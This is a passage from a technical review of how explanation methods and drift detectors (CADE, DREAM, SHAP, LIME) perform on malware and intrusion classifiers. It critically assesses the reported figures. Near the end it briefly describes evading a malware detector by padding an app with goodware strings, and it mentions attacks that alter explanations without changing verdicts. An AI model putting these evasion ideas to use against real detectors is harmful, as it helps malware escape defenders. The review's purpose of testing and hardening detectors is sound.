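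Mohammed and Zhang ran two further checks meant to show that the pattern is general. They first repeated the analysis with XGBoost, and certificate bytes again had the highest importance in most runs. However, for the mix without packed goodware, the XGBoost importance scores they report are identical to TabNet's in all five runs, which is probably a copying error. They also trained XGBoost on EMBER, the collection of Windows programs that Kan and colleagues used. In two of three runs, one feature had an importance of 1.0, but the feature was different each time.

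Mohammed and Zhang conclude from this that the classifier relies almost entirely on one feature, but an importance of 1.0 means only that the surrogate tree used a single feature. The classifier combined 500 trees and was more than 95% accurate, so such a simple surrogate may well have been a poor copy of it. The study gives no fidelity figures that would settle this.

Mohammed and Zhang also did not alter any programs to test the rules they found. An evaluator could add certificate bytes to known malware, remove the certificates from signed goodware, and pack both kinds of program with the same tool. If these changes altered the detector's verdicts but not what the programs did, that would confirm that the detector relies on certificates or packing.

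## What can explanations show about data that arrives after training?

When new files arrive, an evaluator can ask whether a file differs from everything in the training data and which of its features make it different. Attributions for the malware score can't show either, because a classifier can give an unusual file a high score based on a few familiar features without using its new ones.

The classifier's confidence is also a poor guide to whether a sample differs from the training data. A model that sorts malware into families assigns probabilities that add up to 1 across the families it knows, even when the sample comes from a new family. It may therefore give 0.95 to a known family that the sample resembles only slightly more than the others. To address this, researchers have built separate models that measure how far a sample lies from the training data.

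### CADE: distance from the known families

*CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) presented a system that later studies still use for comparison. Distances between raw feature lists work badly when samples have over a thousand features, so CADE first compresses each sample into a few numbers. For one set of Android malware, it reduced 1,340 features to seven numbers.

The compression uses an autoencoder, a neural network in which an encoder compresses the input x and a decoder tries to rebuild it as x̂. Training minimizes

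average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × average of [(1 − y) d² + y max(0, m − d)²]

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second part, the contrastive loss, is computed on pairs of training samples, and d is the distance between their compressed versions. If both samples belong to the same family, y is 0 and the loss is d², so training pulls them together. If they belong to different families, y is 1 and training pushes them apart until d is at least m. The constant λ sets the balance between the two parts.

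CADE then calculates a centre for each family, which is the average of its compressed training samples. Some families are more spread out than others, so CADE scales distances by the median absolute deviation (MAD). If d̃ is the median distance of a family's training samples from their centre, then

MAD = b × median of |d − d̃|

where b is a constant. A new sample at distance d gets the score |d − d̃| / MAD for that family. CADE flags the sample as drifting if its score exceeds 3.5 for every family. An invented example with b = 1.5 shows the calculation.

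| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Distances of five training samples | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 2.8 | 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 |
| Median distance | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| MAD | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Distance of the new sample | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Score of the new sample | 6.0 | 4.0 |

Both scores exceed 3.5, so CADE flags the sample. If the sample's distance from family B were 5.4, its score there would be 3.2 and CADE would accept it, although it would still be closer to family A. The formula can also give a high score to a sample very close to a family's centre. A sample exactly at family A's centre would score 1.4 / 0.3 = 4.7 for that family, which is above the 3.5 threshold.

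To explain why it flagged a sample, CADE takes the family with the nearest centre, here A, and uses the training sample closest to that centre as a reference. It then searches for a small set of features whose values, when copied from the reference to the new sample, move the new sample towards the centre.

| Features copied from the reference | Distance to A's centre |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2 |
| Address of an advertising server | 3.1 |
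| Permission to send text messages | 2.5 |
| Call that sends text messages | 2.6 |
| Permission and call together | 1.5 |

Copying the last two features gives a score for family A of 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33, so those two features explain the flag. Real samples have too many features to try every combination, so CADE gives each feature a probability of being copied and adjusts the probabilities step by step, with a penalty for copying many features.

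The result explains why the sample doesn't look like family A. This may have little to do with why the malware detector caught or missed it.

### How well CADE's flags and explanations held up

Yang and colleagues left each of eight Android malware families out of training in turn and checked whether CADE flagged its samples. CADE's average F1 was 0.96, compared with 0.80 for Transcend, the forerunner of Barbero and colleagues' rejection method, and 0.72 for an autoencoder without the contrastive loss. They also trained CADE on ten families of Windows malware from a security company. It then detected 153 of 160 new families, with an F1 of 0.95.

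When it learned 15 families, F1 fell to 0.87. Most of the false alarms were new versions of known families, and some of these were further from the training data than the new families were. These samples count as errors only because the test defined drift as a new family. They may be the most useful ones for someone checking a detector to examine, since known families caused most of the increase in misses on BODMAS.

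The team tested the explanations on one Android malware family, FakeDoc, and one network attack, Infiltration, in which malware from an email attachment scans the network for weaknesses.

| | FakeDoc | Infiltration |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance before copying | 5.36 | 11.72 |
| Average distance after copying | 0.07 | 2.35 |
| Average number of features copied | 44.7 of 1,340 | 16.2 of 83 |
| Samples that moved back inside the boundary | 97.6% | 1.4% |

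For Infiltration, copying the chosen features removed 80% of the distance but left nearly every sample outside the boundary, so the explanations were incomplete. Shortening the distance is also an easy test to pass, because copying every feature would make the sample identical to the reference. Even the 44.7 features for FakeDoc are less selective than they seem, since most of the 1,340 strings are probably missing from both apps, and copying those strings would change nothing.

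The lists can still be informative. For one FakeDoc sample, CADE picked 42 features that set it apart from GingerMaster, the nearest family. Many concerned reading and sending text messages, which fits analysts' reports that FakeDoc signs victims up for paid services by text message. Another feature was the permission to disable the lock screen, which lets the app send messages while the phone is locked.

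In the Windows data, samples of the banking malware Tinba differed from their nearest family in the packing tool, a memory setting and an imported encryption library. The first two features reflect how the file was built and are weak evidence of what it does. A file can therefore be unusual for reasons unrelated to the attack, and a classifier can also label a file correctly for such reasons.

### DREAM: is the classifier likely to be wrong?

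CADE does not use the classifier whose data it monitors. *DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters by training a malware detector on Drebin's features and checking whether drift scores were higher for the apps the detector misclassified. The data contained 4,410 malicious and 43,641 benign apps from 2015 to 2020. The table gives each score's AUC.

| Drift score | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 | Average, 2016–2020 |
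|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's own uncertainty | 0.631 | 0.600 | 0.662 | 0.647 |
| Barbero and colleagues' method | 0.733 | 0.587 | 0.599 | 0.660 |
| CADE | 0.721 | 0.739 | 0.487 | 0.645 |
| HCC | 0.708 | 0.605 | 0.654 | 0.667 |
| DREAM | 0.754 | 0.866 | 0.763 | 0.791 |

On average, CADE predicted errors no better than the detector's own uncertainty did, and by 2020 it was slightly worse than guessing. Its encoder was trained on old data, so it may also become less accurate over time. Predicting errors is harder than the task CADE was mainly built for, but it is closer to what an operator needs. Being unlike the training data is evidently not the same as being misclassified, as the Dowgin classifier's success with Kuguo also suggests.

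DREAM is also an autoencoder, but it involves the classifier in training. Some of its compressed numbers stand for malicious behaviours, such as stealing private information, remote control or demanding a ransom. The others have no assigned meaning. The training loss has four parts. Two are the reconstruction error and contrastive loss from CADE, and a third penalizes wrong answers about which behaviours are present. The fourth compares the classifier's output M for the original sample with its output for the reconstruction:

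L = −Σ M(x)_c log M(x̂)_c, over all classes c

Suppose the classifier gives a sample probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two families. If it gives the autoencoder's reconstruction of that sample the same probabilities, the loss is 0.33, but if it gives 0.2 and 0.8, the loss is 1.47. The autoencoder should preserve what the classifier needs from a familiar sample, so a large disagreement is a sign of drift. DREAM's drift score adds this disagreement to the classifier's uncertainty about the original sample. Calculating the score requires no training data, which helps when an operator can't store a large malware collection alongside the detector.

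DREAM explains drift by replacing numbers in a sample's compressed representation with those of a reference sample, rather than replacing individual strings. An analyst might learn that the sample differs from its predicted family in its remote-control behaviour, which is easier to check than a list of 40 strings. The analyst can then correct the family and behaviour labels, and DREAM updates the classifier and the drift detector together.

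To measure the benefit, He and colleagues held out one of eight malware families, labelled a few drifting samples, and updated a classifier that identifies a sample's family. The table gives F1 scores on the remaining test samples for classifiers that use Drebin's features. Malradar is a newer collection of Android malware, and "labels only" means ordinary retraining.

| Samples labelled | Drebin data, labels only | Drebin data, DREAM | Malradar, labels only | Malradar, DREAM |
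|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| 40 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

DREAM's gains are largest when labels are scarce, but they also depend on the features. With MaMaDroid's features on Malradar and 30 labels, DREAM's F1 was 0.73, compared with 0.72 for ordinary retraining. DREAM also did better when 10% of 50 labels were wrong, with an F1 of 0.95 on the Drebin data, compared with 0.82 for ordinary retraining.

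These results are weaker evidence for the explanations than for the update method. The experiment simulated the analysts' corrections, so it doesn't show how well people would use DREAM. The behaviour labels also applied to whole families, so a FakeInstaller app that no longer used text messages would keep its text-message label. The experiment therefore can't show whether DREAM can identify an individual app's behaviour.

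In a direct comparison of explanations by feature, CADE and DREAM both removed 97% of the distance to the reference. He and colleagues then calculated each changed sample's drift score and the share of training samples that scored at least as high. That share would be about 50% for a typical training sample. It was 33% after DREAM's changes and 17% after CADE's, so the changed samples were still somewhat unusual even though they lay close to the reference. The measure favours DREAM because it uses DREAM's own drift score, which DREAM's explanations are designed to reduce.

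### Comparing the rules from successive periods

Another approach is to train a simple, readable model on each period's data and compare the models. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* did this with decision trees for the six largest malware families in EMBER2024. The trees used only ten features and applied at most six tests to each file.

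The study turns each tree into a set of rules. A feature's importance is the share of each rule's conditions that mention it, summed over all the rules. Suppose one period's tree has two rules, one that tests entropy (how random the bytes look) and library A, and one that tests only entropy. Entropy gets 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and library A gets 0.5, or 75% and 25% of the total. If the next tree tests entropy and library B in one rule and only library B in the other, the shares are 25% for entropy and 75% for library B. An analyst can easily see this change and look up what library B does.

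It is harder to tell whether such changes are connected with a loss of accuracy. The similarity of successive trees had an average correlation of 0.42 with the next change in accuracy when the trees separated one malware family from another and each period lasted two months. Across the six families, the correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.81. The rejection rate from Barbero and colleagues' method had an average correlation of 0.23.

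When the trees separated malware from goodware, as a detector does, no measure of change reliably tracked the change in accuracy. One measure's correlation with it was 0.8 for the wacatac family and −0.85 for cosmu. Each correlation was calculated from few periods, and the study reports the best of several measures, so even the correlation of 0.42 may be too high.

The study also trained a new tree for each period, so its comparison shows which features were useful at different times, but not whether a single fixed detector still relies on the same features. Two trees can differ even if the malware hasn't changed, because training may select different features that carry the same information.

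Jurečková and Jureček (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis*, created drift themselves so that they would know when it occurred. They used a program that modifies malware to evade detection, then compared rules for the original and modified samples of six families. Their method detected drift with 92% accuracy and identified the conditions that had changed. This is a useful check that the method works on known drift, but real malware also changes in ways that such a program does not imitate.

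### Do correct verdicts still rest on the same behaviour?

A detector can keep giving the right answer while relying on worse evidence. In the earlier FakeInstaller example, sending text messages contributed 2.48 of the app's score of 3.55. Suppose a later version stops sending text messages but contacts a server whose address has a weight of 1.20. Its score would be 2.27, so with a threshold of 2, Drebin would still detect it.

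| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Sending text messages | 2.48 | 0 |
| Telephony hardware and phone state | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Server address | 0 | 1.20 |
| Total | 3.55 | 2.27 |

Recall is unchanged, but more than half the score now comes from an address that the attackers can replace at any time. Without the address, the score falls to 1.07 and Drebin misses the app. An evaluator who compared the explanations for the two versions would see this weakness before it caused an error.

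A detector should catch a new kind of attack for new reasons, so a change in its reasons is a problem only if the new ones have nothing to do with the attack. For instance, Chow and colleagues compared old and new weights in the drift forensics study and found that the improved detection of Dnotua depended partly on a common tracking tool. Fomin's retention score makes a similar comparison between datasets instead of periods.

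Haque and colleagues measured how much explanations changed over most of LAMDA's 12 years. For each month, they calculated SHAP values for 100 apps, listed the 100 most important features and compared the list with the previous month's. They measured the difference by the Jaccard distance, the fraction of all features on the two lists that appear on only one of them. On LAMDA it was usually close to 0.9, so successive lists shared only about 18 features. On API Graph the distance was lower and fell over time.

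Much of this turnover could be noise. A sample of 100 apps is small for a detector with 4,561 features, Kernel SHAP relies on random sampling, and a few large malware families can dominate one month and be rare in the next. Comparing two random samples from the same month would show how much the lists differ without any drift. The analysis also pools all the apps, so it can't separate a change in the reasons for correct verdicts from a change in the kinds of malware that arrived.

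Comparing behaviours would avoid some of these problems, because two different strings can be signs of the same behaviour. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* proposes a way to do this. Its most important features for a file are matched to techniques in ATT&CK and a similar catalogue of malware behaviours. If M is the resulting set of techniques and R is the set that another tool found in the file, the consistency score is

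C = 2 |M ∩ R| / (|M| + |R|)

If the explanation points to three techniques, the tool found four, and two are on both lists, then C = 4 / 7 = 0.57. A high score means the explanation is plausible, but the verdict may still be wrong. A low score may only mean that the catalogue or the tool missed something.

The consistency score is one part of a system for analysts who receive more suspicious Windows files than they can examine. The system ranks each week's files by their estimated probability of being malicious and adds an explanation and a drift flag to each. The flag does not affect the ranking, so an unusual file that the detector classifies as harmless stays near the bottom. Someone looking for missed attacks would have to search the flagged files separately.

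So far the system is a design with a detailed test plan and no results. The plan includes tests of whether the consistency score is higher for correct verdicts than for wrong ones, and whether explanations become less accurate or less stable between the first and last test weeks. The paper also describes related work by Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, who used integrated gradients to explain drift in Windows malware and separately compared the behaviours of drifting and ordinary samples. The difference in behaviour was clear for some malware families but not for others.

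### A check on the newest labelled data

Before deployment, an evaluator can combine these methods in a trial run that uses the newest labelled data in place of future data and keeps the classifier fixed.

1. **Hold back the newest months.** Train the classifier and the drift detector on older data only, then run both on the held-back files. Researchers have tested this kind of split thoroughly, as earlier sections describe.

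2. **Sort the files by verdict and by drift score.** Errors on unusual files suggest gaps in the training data. Errors on familiar-looking files suggest wrong labels, a badly placed boundary or missing features. Correct verdicts on unusual files need a closer look, because they may depend on a feature that happened to survive. Drift scores can separate new families from known ones well, but the best AUC for predicting a malware detector's errors in He and colleagues' comparison was 0.79, so some files will end up in the wrong group.

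3. **Compare explanations for correct verdicts, old against new.** Do this within each malware family, and group features by behaviour where possible. Compare two random halves of the old data as well, to see how much explanations vary without drift. Haque and colleagues compared explanations across months, but not within families or for correct verdicts alone.

4. **Alter the features that have gained importance.** If the score now depends on a server address, replace the address and run the classifier again. This is the same test that evaluators use for suspected shortcuts, and it has exposed real weaknesses in network classifiers. CADE and DREAM alter features to see whether a sample looks more familiar, which doesn't show whether the detector's verdict would survive the change.

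5. **Decide what to do.** The evaluator can add training data, remove a fragile feature or plan an early update. There is good evidence that labelling selected samples helps. When Yang and colleagues moved an Android detector to a newer collection, its F1 was 0.70, and adding 100 apps chosen by CADE raised it to 0.91. The added apps came from the same collection as the test apps, though, so the result doesn't show how well the updated detector would handle still later ones.

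None of these studies tested the whole procedure, so they don't show that a detector whose explanations have changed will make more errors later than one whose explanations have stayed the same. LAMDA's long time span would allow such a test. Researchers could train several detectors on the early years, choose those with similar scores on the following year, and measure how much the explanations for their correct verdicts had changed by then. If comparing explanations helps predict later errors, the detectors with the largest changes should lose the most recall in later years.

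## When do explanations mislead the person who checks the classifier?

An evaluator who uses explanations to look for shortcuts depends on the explanation method to describe the classifier correctly. If the method misses a spurious feature, the evaluator may approve a classifier that will fail. If it highlights a feature that the classifier hardly uses, the evaluator may remove something useful or reject a sound model. Researchers have documented both kinds of error.

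### Different methods, different features

Nadeem and colleagues compared SHAP and LIME on the 140 connections they had explained for their botnet detector. On average, the two methods disagreed on 25.5% of the top three features. Each connection has only 12 features, so two random lists of three would disagree on about 75%. The methods agreed much more than random lists would, but they still differed widely on some connections. The table shows the size of each feature's share, ignoring its direction, for one false alarm.

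| Feature | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Connection state | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Bytes sent by the source | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Start time | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Destination port | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Source port | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Only the start time is in the top three for both methods.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six explanation methods on four neural networks. Two detect Android malware, one detects malicious PDF files, and one finds vulnerabilities in source code. For the network that finds vulnerabilities, each method produced a different list of the ten most important features.

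LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, a relative of LIME designed for security data, randomly alter the input, so they also gave different results when the team reran them on the same input. Their lists of top features overlapped by less than half between runs. For a network that reads an Android app's instructions, where one input can have over 500,000 features, the overlap was 4% or less. Integrated gradients and other methods that calculate directly from the network's weights gave the same list every time. The team made only 500 altered copies of each input for LIME and LEMNA, and more copies should give steadier lists. An evaluator can also run a method several times and keep only the features that recur.

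An explanation method may fail to identify any relevant features. For one harmless Android app, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero. LIME, LEMNA and SHAP rely on altered copies of the app, some of which must receive the opposite verdict, but removing features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. Warnecke and colleagues found that 5% of copies with the opposite verdict can be enough, but only 31% of the harmless apps reached that level. Missed malware probably has the same problem because the classifier also treats it as harmless. Missed attacks are among the cases an evaluator most wants to understand.

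Disagreement alone doesn't show which method is wrong, since the methods define a feature's share differently.

### Correlated features divide or swap credit

Interventional SHAP, the version software often uses, fills in the features not yet revealed as if all features were independent. Conditional SHAP fills them in with values typical of files that share the revealed features. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) prove in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* that conditional SHAP can give credit to features that a detector never uses.

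Suppose a detector uses only a file's entropy. It outputs 0.9 for high entropy and 0.1 for low entropy. Half of all files have high entropy, so the average output is 0.5, and a high-entropy file scores 0.4 above that. The file also has a second feature, which the detector ignores. The table shows how conditional SHAP divides the 0.4 between the two features.

| Files with the second feature that have high entropy | Share of entropy | Share of the second feature |
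|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.48 | −0.08 |

The detector is the same in every row. In the first row, the second feature carries all the information about the entropy and gets half the credit. When *m* features carry the same information, each gets 1/*m* of the credit. The credit changes sign between the second and last rows, so a feature the detector doesn't use can appear to indicate malware in one dataset and goodware in another. An evaluator who compares explanations from two periods could mistake this difference for a change in how the detector works.

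Interventional SHAP would assign 0.40 to entropy and 0 to the second feature in every row, which describes the detector better. To compute these values, it may run the detector on combinations of features that no real file has.

Mohseni and colleagues measured how closely groups of features are related in Windows programs. In EMBER and BODMAS, byte counts, entropy and strings were clearly correlated. For EMBER2024, they instead calculated how much more information two groups give about the verdict together than separately. The high values they found are not evidence of correlation, although they treat them as a further violation of independence. Independent features can also be informative only in combination, like the two one-bit fields in the earlier traffic example.

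They also tested duplicate features, on EMBER only, by pairing 20 features with exact copies and comparing SHAP values before and after. With LightGBM, the originals' total SHAP value fell from 4.08 to 2.06, a loss of 49.5%, close to the 50% that the formula predicts. As the team added up to 100 copies, the loss stayed between 40% and 50%, although the formula predicts it would approach 100%. With XGBoost the results were erratic, and some groups of features lost more than 80% of their credit while others gained.

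The test is weaker support for the proof than the 49.5% figure suggests. Mohseni and colleagues say they held the detectors fixed, but they explain the results by how the trees split on the copies. Detectors trained before the copies existed can't split on them, so the team probably retrained the detectors. If so, the new detectors do use some of the copies, and SHAP correctly credits them.

An evaluator can overlook a shortcut when SHAP spreads its attribution over many related features, because each share is small. One remedy is to add up the shares of features that come from the same part of a file, then alter or remove those features together. The evaluator should also record which version of SHAP and which background data produced the values.

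### Inputs that could not exist

Explanation methods other than SHAP can also create impossible traffic, such as a UDP connection with flags that exist only in TCP. The classifier was not trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary.

In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) consider two classifiers that behave identically on every input that obeys a stated set of rules. They prove that a method that uses only such inputs gives both classifiers the same explanation, provided its random choices are the same. A method that also uses impossible inputs may give them different explanations, even though the classifiers behave identically on all valid traffic.

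The team then built protocol-aware versions of four methods. Its version of LIME draws values from the training data and repairs any that break a protocol rule. The team compared it with ordinary LIME on four traffic datasets and three kinds of classifier. In six of the 12 combinations, ordinary LIME listed the same top features in every run. With the protocol-aware version, the average overlap in those six was 0.575.

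The choice of inputs also affected a common test of an explanation's accuracy. The test replaces important features with their average values and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. For LIME, the correlation changed sign in five of the 12 combinations. The table gives the average correlation for the neural network.

| Method | Ordinary version | Protocol-aware version |
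|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. Two of the four methods did clearly worse on this test when they followed the protocol rules more closely. That doesn't prove that protocol-aware explanations are less accurate, because the test replaces features with averages, which can itself create impossible traffic. The results also don't show that the ordinary explanations are wrong. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure how often the ordinary methods broke the rules. Their version of LIME both changed the sampling and added repairs, so they can't tell which change mattered.

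The experiment shows that an explanation may be perfectly repeatable because of how the method generates inputs. An evaluator who changes a feature to check a finding should also adjust any fields that depend on that feature.

### Does the explanation depend on the model at all?

Some explanation methods depend more on the input than on the classifier. Nadeem and colleagues describe a simple test for this from Julius Adebayo and others. The test resets a trained neural network's weights to random values, erasing what it learned, and then generates the explanations again. A good explanation should change completely. With some methods, the explanations still reflected patterns in the input, so they could look sensible even for a network with random weights. An evaluator can run this test quickly on a security classifier, but passing it is only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can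 depend on the model and still be wrong.

### A spurious feature that nobody suspects

Evaluators often don't know in advance which spurious feature to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help in that situation. They planted a known spurious signal in X-rays and dog photos by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to images it had assigned to other classes moved more than 85% of them into the marked class.

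When an image contained the tag, attribution methods highlighted it for both faulty models and sound models that ignored it, so an evaluator could wrongly reject a sound model. No attribution method reliably revealed the blur.

The team also compared the explanations of faulty and sound models for images without the signal, and concluded that the explanations did not reveal the fault. The figures are less clear. When the signal was a tag in hand X-rays, the similarity between the two models' explanations was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of four methods, which is weak by the team's own rule of thumb. The explanations did differ, but a person with only one model cannot make this comparison.

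In a study that gives more direct evidence, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a model before. The table gives the median ratings of the faulty model.

| Explanation | Not warned about spurious signals | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
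| Concept test | 3 | 2 |

The concept test, TCAV, measures how strongly predictions depend on a concept that the user has to name beforehand. Explanations made people more doubtful, but a rating of 3 does not amount to rejecting the model. Only people who had both a warning and the concept test rejected it.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain information that people can't see. They trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on images of simple shapes, then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single explanation whether it came from a faulty model. With attribution maps from models it had not seen, this classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It often succeeded even when the image did not contain the planted signal.

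This shows that the information exists, but it does not yet help an evaluator find an unknown shortcut. The classifier had learned from models with the same planted signal, so someone had to know the signal beforehand.

Explanations may be easier to check for security classifiers than for image classifiers in one respect, because many security features have readable names. Nadeem and colleagues could spot the start time in a list of 12 features, whereas a blurred background in an image has no name. Detectors that take raw bytes as input are more like image classifiers, and the short decision tree for the VPN detector missed most of the bytes that revealed a missing header.

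### Manipulated explanations

Attackers can manipulate explanations as well as classifiers. Nadeem and colleagues report that researchers have altered inputs to change the explanation without changing the verdict, and vice versa. Malware could therefore escape detection without the explanation revealing how. Warnecke and colleagues point out that such attacks need access to parts of the system, and that applying them directly to program code would probably break the program. But a company that supplies a classifier has that access and may want its product to look sound. Its explanations are therefore weak evidence by themselves, and an evaluator should generate explanations independently and test the classifier on real files.

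### Plausible stories

An explanation that matches an expert's expectations is convincing even if it doesn't describe the classifier. Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, used such a match to measure reliability. They trained a neural network to pick out the important alerts from an intrusion detection system at Tallinn University of Technology. The university's security analysts named five features that determine whether an alert matters. On average, an explanation's top five features included 68% of the analysts' five for DeepLIFT, 53% for LIME, 47% for SHAP and 34% for integrated gradients. Five features picked at random from the roughly 40 available would score about 12%.

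If the network had relied on a shortcut, an accurate explanation would have scored badly, while a method that always named the analysts' five features would have scored 100%. The comparison helps judge whether a network uses sensible evidence only if the explanation is accurate. DeepLIFT also came first in a separate test of whether its shares matched changes in the network's output, with a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.18 to 0.42 for the others. This result is better evidence for DeepLIFT on this network than its agreement with the analysts.

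A plausible explanation can easily claim more than the SHAP values support. Nadeem and colleagues traced the false alarm in the first table to the connection state and the bytes sent, but the SHAP values for these two features have opposite signs, which means they pushed the score in opposite directions. According to SHAP, at most one of them can have contributed to the alarm.

User studies could show how often such mistakes affect decisions, but they are rare. In a 2022 review of explanations in security research, Nadeem and colleagues found user studies in only 14% of cases, although the explanations were most often meant to support people's decisions.

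### Testing the explanation method first

Warnecke and colleagues proposed six criteria for choosing a method:

- **Accuracy:** the classifier's score falls quickly when the features that the method ranks highest are removed.
- **Sparsity:** only a few features receive large shares, so a person can check them.
- **Completeness:** the method gives a usable result for every possible input.
- **Stability:** repeated runs give the same top features.
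- **Efficiency:** the method is fast enough for an analyst's normal work.
- **Robustness:** an attacker can't separate the explanation from the verdict.

The table gives averages over the four networks. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time.

| Method | Accuracy measure (lower is better) | Overlap between runs | Time per explanation |
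|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.3 s |
| LRP | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.05 s |
| LIME | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.2 s |
| Simple gradients | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.005 s |
| LEMNA | 0.70 | 0.29 | 3 min |
| SHAP | 0.82 | 0.28 | 5 s |

Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients or LRP for evaluators who have access to the network's weights, and LIME for those who don't. They rated every method weak on robustness.

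The ranking may not hold for other classifiers. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found SHAP the most accurate of four methods on their neural network, while Kalakoti and colleagues found DeepLIFT the best and integrated gradients the worst on theirs. The accuracy test also favors integrated gradients, because it mostly removes features by setting them to zero, and integrated gradients often uses zeros as its baseline. An evaluator should therefore repeat the comparison on the classifier being checked.

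Planted artifacts provide a more direct test, because the evaluator knows the right answer. For a malware detector, the evaluator could add a meaningless string to half of the malware in a copy of the training data and train a second detector on that copy. If adding the string to harmless files makes the second detector flag them, it relies on the string, and a good explanation method should rank the string near the top. The evaluator should also apply the method to the original detector's verdicts on files with the string, to check whether it wrongly ranks the string highly there too. A method that fails this test is unlikely to find subtler shortcuts, but one that passes may still miss real shortcuts, which are often spread over many features.

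When explanation methods agree, that is weaker evidence of a correct explanation than it seems. In El-Mahmoud and colleagues' audit, the protocol-aware versions of DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had a rank correlation above 0.91 on several datasets, but both explained the same network and chose their reference inputs by the same rule. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods work differently, as LIME and integrated gradients do, though both may still assign importance to a feature that is only a proxy for another.

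### Treating each finding as a hypothesis

*Beyond Measurement Metrics* (Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that doesn't require any explanation to be right. People first explore the explanations for anything surprising and treat each finding only as a candidate. In a separate verification step, they test it with other explanation methods, datasets and models, and with expert judgment. They accept a finding only if technical evidence and expert interpretation both support it. For example, if tests confirm that a classifier recognizes Spotify by its destination port, a network expert decides whether that is a real property of the app or an accident of the recordings.

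An experiment in the same paper shows why verification needs more than one test. The team trained a neural network to identify apps in a widely used dataset of VPN and ordinary traffic, hiding the IP addresses throughout. The team then also hid the ports and the TCP sequence and acknowledgement numbers.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Network with only addresses hidden | 93.6% |
| Same network, ports and TCP numbers also hidden in the test data | 50.2% |
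| Network retrained with all these fields hidden | 91.1% |
| Decision trees that use only ports and TCP sequence numbers | 93.3% |

Retraining recovered most of the loss in the second row, as it did in some of the earlier tests with hidden IP addresses, so that row alone would overstate how much the network needs the ports and TCP numbers. The retrained network may still rely on other traces of the recordings. Cherepanov and colleagues conclude that shortcuts account for much of the performance, and the last row shows that they are enough for a high score on this collection.

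Nobody has yet tested whether people who follow the whole procedure catch more faulty classifiers than people who don't. The procedure also takes time and expertise, as Cherepanov and colleagues acknowledge. Its main advantage is that a misleading explanation usually leads to an unnecessary test instead of a wrong decision.

### Which uses survive

Explanations are still useful for choosing what to test. If an evaluator has thousands of features and time for only 20 experiments, even an imperfect ranking can help them pick the 20.

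Explanations can also help check a specific suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues advise applying attribution to inputs that contain the suspected feature, and to the class it is supposed to indicate. Because attribution can raise false alarms, it doesn't replace tests that alter the feature. For a single alert, an explanation can direct an analyst to the part of a file or connection to examine first, but it isn't evidence that the file or connection is malicious.

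Small differences in rank or share are too unreliable to justify removing a feature. The objections are most serious when explanations are used to certify that a classifier has no shortcuts, which would be their most valuable use before deployment. An explanation that appears to show no shortcuts may mean that the classifier is sound, that the method failed, or that the reader didn't recognize the problem.

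## What can be guaranteed or required before deployment?

Unlike an explanation, a mathematical proof can rule out some kinds of failure for every possible input. Operators can limit the harm from failures that no proof covers by letting the classifier decline to classify difficult cases, testing it before it can block anything, and watching for drift once it is in use.

### Properties that hold for every input

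Attackers often evade a detector by adding harmless content to malware. The FakeInstaller app from the first section has a score of 3.55, and Drebin flags it if the threshold is 2. Strings that are common in goodware have negative weights. If attackers add enough of these strings to lower the score by 1.6, it falls to 1.95 and the app passes, although it works as before.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, trained classifiers that provably resist this kind of evasion. The property they used is monotonicity. For a feature j and a score F, it requires

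F(x) ≤ F(x′), for all inputs x and x′ with x_j ≤ x′_j and x_i = x′_i for every other feature i

A classifier is monotonic in feature j if raising that feature alone never lowers the score. For a linear model such as Drebin, this is true exactly when the weight of feature j is not negative. Checking it in more complex models requires a search.

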